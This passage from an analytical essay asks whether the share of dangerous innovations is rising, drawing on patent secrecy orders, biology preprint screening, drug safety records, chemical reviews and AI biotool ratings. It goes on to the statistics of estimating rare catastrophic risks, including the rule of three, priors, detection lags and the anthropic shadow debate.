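Three defence agencies account for 227 of the 231 extra orders. Navy orders rose from 55 to 168, Air Force orders from 43 to 113, and Defense Technology Security Administration orders from 2 to 46. FAS counts 25 orders on private inventors' inventions in 2023 and none in 2024, so the extra orders covered inventions from government staff, contractors and, in nine cases, abroad.

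The patent office has one type of order mainly for controlling exports, another for applications that contain classified information, and a general type for the rest. Orders for classified information rose from 8 to 94, after only one in total from 2020 to 2022. The government had presumably classified most of that information before the patent office saw it. Defence agencies and their contractors may simply have filed many more classified applications, perhaps after holding some back. But export-control orders and general orders also rose steeply, which could mean that reviewers became stricter or that the list of sensitive subjects grew. The yearly counts don't show which explanation is right, and the current list is itself classified, as Nestor (2026) notes in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*.

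The jump doesn't seem to have lasted. In the video *Your patent sucks*, the patent attorney Steve Hansen (2026) gives a total of 6,543 orders in effect, 72 more than at the end of fiscal 2024. The total had grown by 316 during fiscal 2024. Unless agencies cancelled far more old orders than usual, they imposed far fewer new ones in 2025.

Earlier movements are just as hard to interpret. New orders rose by 66 per cent in 2011, and FAS found no official explanation. In 2014 Aftergood couldn't tell whether sensitive inventions had become more common or agencies more restrictive. The 20-year high in the title of his article refers to orders in effect, which pile up as agencies renew them. The number of new orders had fallen from 139 to 97.

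### What secrecy orders leave out

The Second World War shows how much secrecy rules can change the share of patent applications kept secret. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, estimates that the patent office put about 1 in 25 wartime filings under secrecy. Between 2005 and 2015 it issued 1,171 secrecy orders out of 5.8 million applications, or about 1 in 5,000. In wartime, a recommendation from any one of four agencies was enough to impose an order, but all four had to agree to lift it. In November 1945 a general order cancelled most of the secrecy orders at once. Officials had issued about 11,200 during the war, and fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, although the inventions were no less dangerous than before.

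A secrecy order is also a poor sign of how much damage an invention could do, because the test is whether publication would hurt the United States. In 1977 Gerald Ross applied for a patent on a way to defeat radio jamming, and a secrecy order delayed the patent until 2014. A 1971 list of sensitive subjects included chemical warfare agents, but also inflatable boats and solar generators. *Do Patents Enable Disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2023) identified 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that had once been secret, many of them for radar, antennas, ammunition and explosives.

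The share of inventions under secrecy orders can also change with who funds research. Under a 2010 defence directive described by FAS, reviewers may recommend secrecy for an invention in which the government has a property interest if disclosure "might" be detrimental, but for a purely private invention they must find that it "would" be. If the government funded a larger share of inventions, secrecy orders could rise even if neither the rule nor the inventions changed.

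Orders also change what people invent and patent. Gross found that firms that received many wartime orders moved their patenting into other fields, and that the effect lasted until at least 1960. De Rassenfosse and colleagues estimate that an order reduces follow-on inventions by 40 per cent while it is in force. Inventors who fear an order may also choose not to apply for a patent. These responses lower later counts in sensitive fields, so a fall in orders may partly result from earlier orders.

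Many dangerous discoveries never reach this screening, which covers only inventions that someone wants to patent in the United States. The reviewers also don't look for side effects, so they would have had no reason to stop a patent on a new refrigerant that seemed safe in 1928.

### Preprints in biology

The largest count in biology comes from bioRxiv, a website where biologists post papers before peer review. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (2026), Sharma, Singh and colleagues screened the titles and abstracts of 52,713 papers from 2024 and 2025. A program first searched for terms from official control lists, including the names of viruses, bacteria, toxins and chemical weapons, and kept 2,361 papers, or 4.5 per cent. A language model, GPT-4.1, then scored the newest 1,000 of these from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria.

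Nine of the criteria cover dual use research of concern, the US category for work that others could directly misapply. Three cover pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Sharma and colleagues devised the other five, which they call governance criteria, to identify practical details such as production methods. The model scored every paper three times, and papers that averaged 3 or more on any one criterion were flagged.

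The program removed more than 95 per cent of the 52,713 biology papers, and the model flagged 232 of the 1,000 it scored from the remainder. The resulting 23 per cent therefore doesn't apply to biology papers as a whole. The last column of the table gives a rough share for all 52,713, assuming that the program missed no worrying papers and that the 1,361 unscored papers resemble the scored ones.

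| Criteria | Flagged among the 1,000 scored | Implied share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the 17 | 232 | 1 in 96 |
| Pandemic pathogens | 142 | 1 in 157 |
| Dual use research of concern | 114 | 1 in 196 |
| Governance | 53 | 1 in 421 |
| At least one from each of the three groups | 13 | 1 in 1,717 |

Even within one study, then, the share varies eighteenfold with the strictness of the definition.

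To test the scoring, Sharma and colleagues also ran it on 500 random papers that the program had rejected, which averaged 0.02, and on 500 from a server that mostly covers other sciences, which averaged 0.001. The 1,000 selected papers averaged 1.16, so the scores do depend on a paper's subject. But when a second model, gpt-oss-120b, scored the selected papers, the average was only 0.19, about a sixth as high. GPT-4.1's scores also varied across its three runs, which were consistent enough for tentative conclusions on eight of the 17 criteria and for firm conclusions on none. The paper also gives several criteria different names in different places, so it's hard to tell what some of the reliability figures refer to.

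None of these tests can show whether a flagged paper is dangerous. Experts would have to read a large sample, which Sharma and colleagues leave for later work. Their instructions to the model suggest that many flags concern the study of natural threats. The worked example is a study comparing how H5N1 flu strains from people, cattle and mountain lions spread among hamsters, and it gets 4 out of 5 for both host range and airborne transmission. Such a study may describe a dangerous virus without making it more dangerous.

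A search for known agents will also tend to miss new kinds of danger. For example, a paper about building mirror-image bacteria might not mention any listed virus or toxin.

The screening doesn't show a trend because it combines two years and scores only the newest papers. Running the same model with the same criteria on every year of bioRxiv would keep the scoring consistent, but it still wouldn't isolate new hazards. The list of agents includes the virus that causes COVID-19, so a wave of pandemic papers would raise the share even if none of them contained a hazardous discovery.

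### Journals, funders and laboratories

Journal editors flag far fewer papers. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) reports that after editors agreed in 2003 to screen for dangerous results, the American Society for Microbiology's journals sent 3 of 16,000 manuscripts for extra security review, about 1 in 5,300. The Nature Publishing Group identified 28 of 74,000 biology submissions as dual use between 2005 and 2008, about 1 in 2,600, and rejected none of them for that reason.

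The implied share on bioRxiv is about 55 times as high as the share at the microbiology journals, even though bioRxiv covers all of biology and should, if anything, receive a smaller proportion of papers on dangerous pathogens. Most of the gap probably reflects different screening criteria rather than a rise in dangerous research over the two decades between the figures. The editors were looking for manuscripts that might be too dangerous to publish, while the model flagged any clear sign of certain kinds of research.

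Even within a single publisher, the share depends on what is counted. *Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023) describes how the microbiology society's 16 journals screen manuscripts for possible misuse. Software searches for listed agents and worrying phrases, and reviewers answer a set of questions about how the work could be misused. An editor-in-chief examines anything either flags, sometimes with a committee that includes current and former government advisers. Counting software matches would give a fairly large share, while counting papers that reach the committee would give a tiny one. Counting only papers rejected or redacted over dual-use concerns would give a share of zero, because the journals had never done either.

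Funders have also found few cases. By the end of 2006, the Wellcome Trust, a large British research charity, had identified three proposals that needed extra security scrutiny. Between 2009 and early 2014, it flagged two more and rejected both for scientific reasons. Rappert doesn't give the total number of applications, so we can't calculate a share from these counts.

Rappert finds the low counts puzzling. After 2001 the US government spent billions more on biodefence research, much of it on the type of work that might cause concern. If reviewers were good at detecting such work, they should have flagged more of it. Instead, people kept citing the same few experiments. This may be because the early stages of review relied on scientists to recognize the dangers in their own projects, and many organizations thought scientists knew too little about misuse to do this well.

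Many journals weren't checking manuscripts for dual-use risks. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey by Resnik and colleagues, to which 155 life science journals replied. Only 7.7 per cent had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts, and 5.8 per cent had reviewed one in the previous five years. One editor had handled such manuscripts without having heard the term "dual use". This matters because, as *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* notes, many concerns come to light only when researchers prepare to publish.

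Counting workplaces instead of papers gives a much larger figure. *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* reports that 123 of 350 survey respondents at US institutions, or 35 per cent, said their workplace did research they considered dual use research of concern. The figure was 43 per cent at public institutions and 18 per cent at private companies. Workplaces with larger biosafety teams were more likely to report such research. This may be because institutions that do dangerous work hire more safety staff, or because larger teams notice more of it.

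The US definition has also changed. The National Academies proposed seven categories of worrying experiments in 2003, and the government issued new policies in 2014, 2024 and July 2026. The official count can therefore rise or fall even if laboratories keep doing the same experiments.

### Medicines

Medicines are easier to follow over time because every approved drug has a known approval date and regulators continue to monitor it. In *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications*, Lasser, Allen and colleagues (2002) studied 548 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 1975 to 1999. Of these, 56 (about 10 per cent) later left the market for safety reasons or received a new boxed warning, the strongest kind on a US drug label. After adjusting for the short time the newest drugs had been on sale, the researchers estimated a 20 per cent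 chance of either outcome over 25 years.

Frank, Himmelstein and colleagues (2014) compared drugs approved before and after a 1992 law that sped up FDA reviews, following each group for up to 16 years. About 21% of the earlier drugs received a new boxed warning or left the market, compared with 27% of the later ones. By that measure, the hazardous share of new drugs rose by about a quarter.

Withdrawals alone suggest the opposite. In the study by Lasser and colleagues, 16 of the 548 drugs (2.9 per cent) left the market. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed 222 drugs approved by the FDA from 2001 to 2010, typically for nearly 12 years. Three of them (1.4 per cent) left the market for safety reasons. With so few cases, the difference could easily be chance, and some of the later drugs may yet be withdrawn.

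Regulators could have caused both trends without any change in the drugs. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to order safety changes to drug labels, which made warnings easier to impose. A drug that might once have left the market can now stay on sale with a strict warning. Faster reviews may also have meant that some side effects were discovered after approval instead of before. In that case, the share of approved drugs that turned out to be harmful rose even though inventors did not produce a larger share of harmful drugs.

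All of these figures omit drugs that regulators refuse to approve. In the early 1960s, for example, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey held up approval of thalidomide, which caused thousands of birth defects in other countries, so a count of approved US drugs from those years would leave it out.

### New chemicals and AI tools for biology

In the United States, a company has to notify the Environmental Protection Agency before it makes most new industrial chemicals. By 2005, according to the Government Accountability Office, the agency had acted to reduce the risks of more than 3,500 of some 32,000 new chemicals, or about 11 per cent. The agency often had little evidence for judging those risks, because companies didn't have to test a chemical before submitting it.

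A 2016 law requires the EPA to make a safety finding on every new chemical and to restrict a chemical if it lacks the information to judge the risk. Previously, a company could go ahead if the EPA took no action within the review period, and the agency says it made formal safety findings on only about a fifth of new chemicals. Suppose that 11 per cent of new chemicals show signs of danger and another 30 per cent have too little data. The EPA could restrict 11 per cent of them under the old rule and 41 per cent under the new one, even if companies submitted the same chemicals. A higher share of restricted chemicals after 2016 is therefore not evidence that chemists are inventing more dangerous ones.

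The first systematic ratings of AI tools that help biologists design proteins or predict how viruses behave are very recent. The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), from RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, rated 57 leading tools for how much they could help someone misuse biology. It placed 13 of them, or 23 per cent, in its highest category, and eight of those 13 were fully open for anyone to use. Because the raters chose leading tools, the share among all biological AI tools is probably lower. A later edition could reveal a trend only if the raters chose and scored tools in the same way. Even then, if they always chose the most capable tools, the share could rise because the best tools had improved.

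### Separating the innovations from the rule

The trends point in different directions, and every one of them has a plausible explanation other than a change in what people invent.

| What is counted | Measured share | Direction | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New secrecy orders per 100,000 published applications | 11 in 2020, 83 in 2024 | Up, after an earlier fall | More defence filings, or stricter reviewers |
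| Biology papers flagged for possible misuse | 1 in 5,300 at microbiology journals, about 1 in 96 on bioRxiv | No comparable series | Different questions |
| Drugs with a new boxed warning or withdrawal | 21 in 100, then 27 in 100 | Up | Faster approval and easier warnings |
| Drugs withdrawn | 2.9%, then 1.4% | Down | Chance, shorter follow-up, or warnings in place of withdrawals |
| New chemicals restricted on review | About 11% by 2005 | Not comparable across 2016 | A new law |
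| Leading biological AI tools with the highest rating | 23% in 2025 | One date only | Choice of tools |

A simple formula separates the possible causes:

m = s × d + (1 − s) × f

- **m** is the measured share, the fraction of all items that reviewers flag.
- **s** is the true hazardous share.
- **d** is the chance that reviewers flag an item that is hazardous.
- **f** is the chance that they flag an item that is harmless.

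When hazardous items are rare, f usually matters most. Suppose 1 in 1,000 papers is hazardous, and reviewers flag 90 per cent of the hazardous papers and 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

| Change | Measured share |
|---|---|
| None | 1.09% |
| The true share doubles | 1.18% |
| The false-flag rate doubles to 2% | 2.09% |

Doubling the number of hazardous papers raises the measured share by only 8 per cent, but if reviewers become slightly more likely to flag harmless papers, it nearly doubles. A broad screening like the one on bioRxiv could therefore miss a large change in the true share, or show one that didn't happen.

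If editors are so cautious that they almost never flag a harmless paper, f is close to zero and the measured share depends on s × d, so it changes with the effort they put into looking. If the research stays the same but editors go from catching 10 per cent of hazardous papers one year to 50 per cent a few years later, the measured share rises fivefold.

An institution can measure the effect of a new rule by applying both the old and the new one to the same year's items. Suppose the old rule flags 50 of 100,000 applications and the new one flags 200. If the new rule flags 220 of 100,000 the following year, the published series jumps from 50 to 220, but only the rise from 200 to 220 needs another explanation. Reviewers might have become more thorough, for example. The institution can check for this by giving them a few old cases each year, without saying which ones, and comparing their verdicts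 with the earlier ones.

### From side effects to catastrophes

Even a perfect series of drug warnings might not reveal the trend for the worst discoveries. In the threshold model described earlier, minor and major harms show the same trend if extreme harms follow a Pareto distribution, but not if harms become rare much faster as severity increases. Almost all the harms in these records are mild, so the records can't show which pattern holds.

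Safety measures can also make the trends diverge. A side effect that affects 1 in 1,000 patients has about a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in a trial of 3,000. Larger trials will find rarer side effects, so they should make approved drugs safer, but nobody can run a trial of a pandemic.

The harm from a drug usually stops growing soon after doctors stop prescribing it, and regulators can add a warning once the first reports come in. Harm from a virus that spreads from person to person can't be limited this way, so responding faster to bad drugs may do little about a danger that has to be stopped before its first use.

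The wartime patents are a rare case in which one record contained both kinds of hazard. Of the roughly 11,200 orders issued during the war, fewer than 800 remained at the end of 1945, and most of those concerned nuclear energy. The wartime total mainly tracked inventions such as radar, codes and synthetic materials.

Counting moderate and catastrophic hazards together can hide a rise in the catastrophic ones. Suppose that a million innovations in one decade include 999 moderate hazards and one that could kill a billion people. In the next decade, another million include 899 moderate hazards and ten that could each kill a billion people. The share of hazardous innovations has fallen by about 9 per cent, while the share that could kill a billion people has risen tenfold.

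## Estimating the rate from a short and incomplete record

No invention has yet destroyed human civilization as a whole, so any estimate of how often such inventions occur must start from a count of zero. That count depends on whose civilization we mean. Bostrom notes that the inventions that let Europeans cross oceans could count as a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. But those peoples hadn't made the inventions, and humanity as a whole survived them.

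### What a count of zero rules out

A record with no black balls rules out high rates but not low ones. If each innovation independently has a chance p of being a black ball, the chance of drawing none in n innovations is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. A higher p would make such a record even less likely, so the 95 per cent upper bound on p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

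The bound depends heavily on what counts as an innovation. It is 3 in 1,000 if people have made 1,000 major technologies without a black ball, and 3 in a million if they have made 1,000,000 patented inventions without one. But there will also be a thousand times as many patented inventions as major technologies in future, so the bound on the expected number of black balls in a future batch as large as the past is about 3 either way.

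If the true rate were at the upper bound, there would be a 95 per cent chance of at least one black ball in the next batch. Nothing in the record suggests that the rate is that high, but the record doesn't rule it out.

The next batch may also arrive sooner than people expect. If patent applications have long grown at their 2024 rate of 4.9 per cent a year and keep doing so, the next fourteen and a half years would bring as many applications as all of history so far. The next fifty years would bring about ten times as many as all of history so far, which raises the bound to 30. If major technologies grow in number by only 1 per cent a year, the bound for the same fifty years is about 2. The choice of unit therefore matters again when the two counts grow at different rates.

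A rising share weakens the bound further, because the rule of three limits only the average past rate. In the last column of the table, the chance that an innovation is a black ball rises in proportion to the number of innovations already made.

| Size of the next batch | Bound if the share stays level | Bound if the share keeps rising |
|---|---|---|
| As large as the past | 3 | 9 |
| Ten times as large | 30 | 360 |

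The same reasoning works with years in place of inventions. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, apply it to the at least 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has survived. By the rule of three, the risk of natural extinction should be below about 1 in 67,000 a year. They use other levels of confidence, and conclude that the yearly risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. They also warn that these limits don't cover dangers that earlier people never faced, such as nuclear and biological weapons. The record for those dangers is much shorter. By the same rule, the 81 years from 1945 to 2026 without a civilization-ending nuclear war rule out only yearly risks above about 3.7 per cent.

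### Laplace's rule and the choice of starting belief

An upper bound isn't a best estimate. To get one, a Bayesian statistician starts with a prior, which is a set of beliefs about the rate before seeing any data, and then updates it. The best-known result is Laplace's rule of succession. After s events in n trials, it puts the chance that the next trial produces an event at

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

With no black balls in 1,000 major technologies, the chance that the next one is a black ball is 1 in 1,002. The chance of at least one in the next 1,000 is about 50 per cent.

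Laplace's rule assumes that every rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely at the start. This is hard to defend for inventions, because it implies that before anyone had invented anything, the first invention had a 50 per cent chance of destroying its inventors, and there was a 99 per cent chance that more than 1 in 100 inventions were black balls.

A log-uniform prior instead gives equal weight to each tenfold range, so the rate is as likely to lie between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Using this prior requires choosing a lowest possible rate. The table shows the results after 1,000 innovations without a black ball.

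| Starting belief | Chance that the next is a black ball | Chance of at least one in the next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All rates equally likely (Laplace) | 1 in 1,002 | 50% |
| Log-uniform, down to 1 in a million | About 1 in 6,300 | 11% |
| Log-uniform, down to 1 in a trillion | About 1 in 20,000 | 3.4% |

All three rows use the same record, yet the estimates differ twentyfold. The difference is even larger for someone who starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the urn contains any black balls. If they use Laplace's prior for the proportion of black balls, assuming there are some, 1,000 clean draws reduce that probability to 0.1 per cent. With the log-uniform prior in the last row, the same draws reduce it only to 42 per cent. A person could therefore become almost certain that the vulnerable world hypothesis is false, or hardly change their mind, depending on which prior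 they chose before looking at any evidence.

Astronomers ran into this problem when estimating how easily life begins. Life seems to have appeared within about half a billion years of the Earth's formation, and a 2002 analysis treated this as strong evidence that life starts easily. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) recounts how later work found that much of this conclusion came from a prior that unintentionally favoured high rates. With a log-uniform prior, the early start was only weak evidence, and quite low rates remained plausible.

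The prior matters much less for hazards that have happened often. If 20 of 1,000 innovations were hazardous, Laplace's rule gives a share of 2.1 per cent and the log-uniform prior gives 2.0 per cent. Analysts with different priors can therefore agree about how common lesser dangers have been while disagreeing widely about black balls.

### How many innovations it takes to see a trend

Detecting a change in the share takes far more data than estimating its level. Suppose researchers want to know whether the share has risen from p₁ to p₂ between two periods. By the usual conventions, they accept a 5 per cent chance of finding a trend that isn't there and want an 80 per cent chance of finding one that is. The number of innovations they need from each period is roughly

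n = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

To detect a rise in the share of dangerous discoveries from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, researchers need about 23,500 innovations from each period. The table gives the numbers needed for other changes from the same starting share.

| Rise in the share | Innovations needed from each period | Hazards expected in the two periods |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.65 million | 1,650 and 1,810 |
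| 50% | 78,400 | 78 and 118 |
| Twofold | 23,500 | 24 and 47 |
| Fivefold | 2,900 | 3 and 15 |

When hazards are rare, detecting a change in their share depends more on the number of hazards than on the number of innovations. Detecting a doubling takes about 70 hazards over the two periods whether the starting share is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, but at 1 in a million researchers have to look through about 23.5 million innovations in each period to find them. A civilization can't collect 70 black balls, so nobody will ever detect a trend in them this way.

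Lists of great inventions are too short for this kind of test. If historians split Huebner's list of 7,200 significant innovations in half, they could reliably detect a rise in the dangerous share from 1 in 1,000 only if it reached more than 4 in 1,000. Even with 5,000 innovations from each period, a test has only about a one in four chance of detecting a doubling of that share, so a result of "no significant trend" would tell us very little.

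There are enough patents and papers, but someone has to judge each one. At an hour each, judging 47,000 innovations would take one expert about 25 years. Mistakes increase the number of innovations reviewers must judge, because even a few false alarms can hide a doubling of the true share. With the error rates in the earlier example of reviewers screening papers, detecting that doubling takes about 222,000 innovations from each period, more than nine times as many as with perfect reviewers.

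The formula also assumes that hazards occur independently, but one dangerous discovery often leads to several others. If hazards came in groups of five, their number would vary much more by chance from one period to the next, and researchers would need about five times as many innovations to tell a real change from chance.

### Dangers that nobody has noticed yet

Recent innovations tend to look safer than they are because hazards take time to recognize. Suppose people recognize half of all hazards within 20 years, half of the rest in the next 20 years, and so on. After 10 years they will have recognized about 29 per cent of the hazards from a given year, and after 40 years 75 per cent. If 1 in 1,000 innovations is hazardous in every year, there will be 0.75 known hazards per 1,000 innovations from 40 years ago but only 0.29 per 1,000 from 10 years ago, so the constant share will appear to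 have fallen by about 60 per cent.

Dividing 0.75 by 75 per cent and 0.29 by 29 per cent corrects both rates to 1 per 1,000. This correction works only if researchers know how long recognition takes. The table applies it to the same two counts under three assumptions about the median lag.

| Assumed median lag | Corrected share 40 years ago | Corrected share 10 years ago | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
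| 10 years | 0.80 per 1,000 | 0.59 per 1,000 | Down 27% |
| 20 years (correct) | 1.00 per 1,000 | 1.00 per 1,000 | Level |
| 40 years | 1.50 per 1,000 | 1.84 per 1,000 | Up 23% |

This error is hard to avoid because known hazards make the lag look shorter than it is. In this example, the true median lag is 20 years throughout. Yet among known hazards, the median is under 14 years for those from 40 years ago and under 5 years for those from 10 years ago, because both groups are missing the hazards with longer lags. Someone who compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that people now notice dangers three times as fast.

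The correction also magnifies random variation in the count. If people know of three hazards from 10 years ago, the best estimate of the true rate is about 10 a year, but anything from 2 to 30 would be reasonably consistent with the count.

Researchers can avoid guessing the lag by comparing innovations at the same age, as some of the drug studies did. They could count only the hazards that people recognized within 10 years of each innovation. This discards 71 per cent of the hazards, so detecting a doubling from 1 in 1,000 takes about 80,000 innovations from each period instead of 23,500. The comparison is fair only if people have not become faster or slower at recognizing hazards.

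How quickly people recognize a danger depends on what kind it is. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, observes that the benefits of innovation tend to be immediate and expected, while the harms tend to be delayed and unexpected. It also discusses a dilemma described by the historian David Collingridge, in which people at first know too little about a technology's dangers to control it well, and by the time they know enough, many have an interest in keeping it as it is.

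According to the article, the problem is less severe when a new technology does harm in a familiar way. If a factory uses an entirely new process but burns fuel or releases a known pollutant, regulators can predict much of the damage. Harms that work in a new way take longer to find, so a list of recent hazards will contain too many of the familiar kind. If half of all hazards are familiar and take a median of 5 years to find, and the other half are new in kind and take a median of 50 years, familiar ones will make up 85 per cent of the hazards known after 10 years.

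Recognition lags also weaken the rule of three. A black ball that acts slowly may already have been drawn without being recognised, so the absence of observed harm is weaker evidence about recent innovations than about older ones. If the median lag is 20 years and innovation grows steadily by 4.9 per cent a year, so many innovations are recent that finding no black balls among n innovations is only as informative as finding none among 0.42n without a lag. The upper bound therefore rises from 3/n to about 7/n.

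### Secrecy and precaution

Some dangerous discoveries are missing from the record because people hide them. If 1,000 of a million innovations are dangerous, and governments and companies keep half of the dangerous ones secret but only 1 per cent of the harmless ones, the public record will show a dangerous share of about 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. If they later keep 80 per cent of the dangerous ones secret, the public share will fall by a further 60 per cent even though the true share hasn't changed.

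When governments release old secrets, they partly correct the error, but in jumps. In November 1945, the United States cancelled secrecy orders en masse, making thousands of wartime inventions public at once. Dating these inventions by the year they became public would create a false burst of dangerous inventions just after the war. Dating them by the year of invention avoids this, but the most recent years then always look safer than they were, because their secret inventions have not yet been released.

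Precaution affects the record differently, because the discovery is public but the harm never happens. *Social Control of Technological Risks* uses nuclear power as an example. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island exposed the public to so little radiation that the projected death toll is zero. The 1986 accident at Chernobyl killed roughly 35 people soon afterwards, and experts expect about 4,000 more to die early from cancer. By comparison, pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010.

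A count of deaths would rank coal as more hazardous than nuclear power. This ranking fairly reflects the harm so far, but it is a poor guide to the harm reactors could do without their safety systems, which is what matters if hazard means potential harm. The article attributes nuclear power's good record to several layers of protection, a small number of facilities run by competent organizations, and widespread agreement that strict control was necessary.

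Better precautions can completely hide a rise in the hazardous share of innovations. Suppose that share doubles from one period to the next, while precautions improve from preventing half of the harms to preventing 90 per cent. The number of harmful innovations per 1,000 then falls by 60 per cent. That figure is the right one for judging how safe the world has become, but as a guide to what scientists are likely to discover next, it would wrongly suggest that hazardous discoveries are becoming rarer.

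Some feared discoveries may never have been dangerous, so they should not all be counted as hazards that precaution kept in check. A danger that people prevented and one that never existed both leave a record of no harm. Cases where precautions lapsed or were loosened can help to tell them apart. Chernobyl, with its dangerous design, untrained operators and bad emergency response, showed what a reactor could do with little protection. Looser rules on recombinant DNA, by contrast, led to none of the epidemics that biologists had feared. But nobody would want to loosen precautions against the worst possible dangers to find out whether they are real.

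### Whether survivors can learn from having survived

A civilization that draws a fatal ball leaves no survivors, so anyone who checks their own civilization's record will find no fatal draws in it, however dangerous their urn is. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this leads people to underestimate the worst risks. They use "anthropic shadow" to mean the part of possible history that nobody could find in their own past. For example, no geologist could discover that an asteroid 100 kilometres wide had hit the Earth within the last million years, because humans would not exist if one had.

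In their simplest model, P is the chance of a vast volcanic eruption in a given period and Q is the chance that humanity survives one. Among worlds where people are still alive afterwards, the fraction that had an eruption is

P × Q / (1 − P + P × Q)

With P at 50 per cent and Q at 10 per cent, the fraction is 1 in 11, so eruptions are 5.5 times rarer in survivors' histories than in reality. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in rates estimated from history for events that would certainly extinguish humanity. They were writing mainly about natural disasters, but a black ball that kills everyone would fit the same description.

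Even if the argument is right, it applies only to dangers that leave few or no survivors. When P is small, the ratio is about 1/Q, so an event that humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving is only about 11 per cent more common than it looks. A disaster that killed 15 per cent of the population, Bostrom's threshold, would leave billions of witnesses, so the absence of any such disaster from modern technology is good evidence about the rate whether or not the argument is right.

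Two urns can illustrate the disagreement over dangers that would kill everyone. Each innovation is a draw from an urn, with a 1 in 100 chance of killing everyone if the urn is dark and a 1 in 10,000 chance if it is pale. A civilization doesn't know which urn it has, and at first thinks each equally likely. It then survives 1,000 draws. If the shadow argument is right, it has learned nothing about which urn it has, because any survivors would see the same clean record. The critics reply that the chance of surviving 1,000 draws is 90 per cent with the pale urn and about 1 in 23,000 with the dark one, so survival favours the pale urn by about 21,000 to 1.

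Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, explains where the factor of 5.5 comes from and why he thinks it should not change the estimate. Suppose survivors look back over n periods and find k eruptions, none of them fatal. The probability of that history is proportional to

P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) × Q^k

The last term, Q^k, is the chance of surviving all k eruptions. It does not contain P, so it does not affect which value of P fits best, and the best fit is k/n. Taking survival as given, as the shadow argument does, means dividing this formula by the chance of surviving all n periods. That chance is lower when P is high, so dividing by it makes high values of P fit relatively better. If survivors find eruptions in 1 period out of 11 and Q is 10 per cent, the best fit rises from 1 in 11 to 1 in 2.

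Thomas calls this a neglect of the base rate. Long survival is evidence that eruptions are rare, and an analyst who treats survival as given ignores that evidence. If survivors include it, it cancels the effect of the shadow, and their estimate is the frequency they observed. *Anthropic Shadow* contains a more general formula that includes both effects. If all probabilities start with equal weight, as Ćirković and colleagues assume, that formula leads to Laplace's rule, with no correction for the shadow.

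A common reply is that people couldn't have observed their own extinction, so they can't learn anything from not having observed it. Thomas answers with Jill, a character on Mars who would exist whatever happened on Earth. Jill studies the Earth's history and can treat its long survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same history. The only difference in what they know is which of the two they are, and Thomas sees no reason why that should affect anyone's view of volcanoes.

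*Against Anthropic Shadow*, an online essay, turns the question into a decision. A player picks one of two guns at random for a game of Russian roulette. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. The player survives the first round and has to play again with either gun. Players who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while those who switch survive about one time in 1,000. There would be no reason to prefer either gun for the second round if surviving the first gave no evidence about which gun was which.

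According to the essay, the shadow argument can still work if we make two further assumptions. The first is that there are very many inhabited planets, so some civilization was almost bound to reach our stage whatever the risks. The second is that our reference class, the group of observers from which we consider ourselves a random member, contains only those who live at the same point in their planet's history as we do. All of them have survived, so our own survival is unsurprising.

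A wider reference class restores most of the evidence. The table shows how strongly 1,000 safe draws favour the pale urn if there are many planets, every civilization has the same population at all times, and none makes more than 2,000 innovations.

| How people think about their own survival | Odds for the pale urn |
|---|---|
| They are random members of those who have survived 1,000 draws | 1 to 1 |
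| They are random members of everyone who ever lives | About 1,200 to 1 |
| Their survival is ordinary evidence | About 21,000 to 1 |

The second row is lower than the third because of the "doomsday argument" that the future is probably short, since we are unlikely to be among the very earliest people. Civilizations with the pale urn last longer, so any particular early position in them is less typical.

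Philosophers disagree about whether to reason in this way. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should think of themselves as random members of a reference class in whichever world is real. Under the self-indication assumption, they should also favour worlds that contain more observers, which cancels the doomsday argument. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, another online essay, shows that neither assumption has to lead to an anthropic shadow. In its example, a cold war on the only inhabited world has either a 99 per cent or a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction, and the two are equally likely at first. If the inhabitants survive, both assumptions give odds of 90 to 1 in favour of the lower risk. They agree because the essay gives every world that survives the same population. If safer worlds also had longer futures, the doomsday argument would make the two assumptions give different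 odds.

The choice of reference class may be less arbitrary than it seems. Brewer and colleagues argue that any class large enough to cover the question leads to the same conclusion in substance, and that a class that is too small gives wrong answers. To estimate how many civilizations survive 1,000 draws, the class would have to include people in civilizations that did not survive that long, but the shadow argument needs a class that excludes them.

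Tegmark and Bostrom accounted for the shadow in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* and still found a low risk. They looked for evidence that survivorship could not distort. If cosmic disasters often sterilized whole regions of space, most observers should live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed rather late. According to Thomas, they concluded with 95 per cent confidence that such disasters happen less than once every 2.5 billion years on average. Ignoring the shadow and using the age of the universe gives 4.5 billion years, so the correction changes the answer by less than a factor of two.

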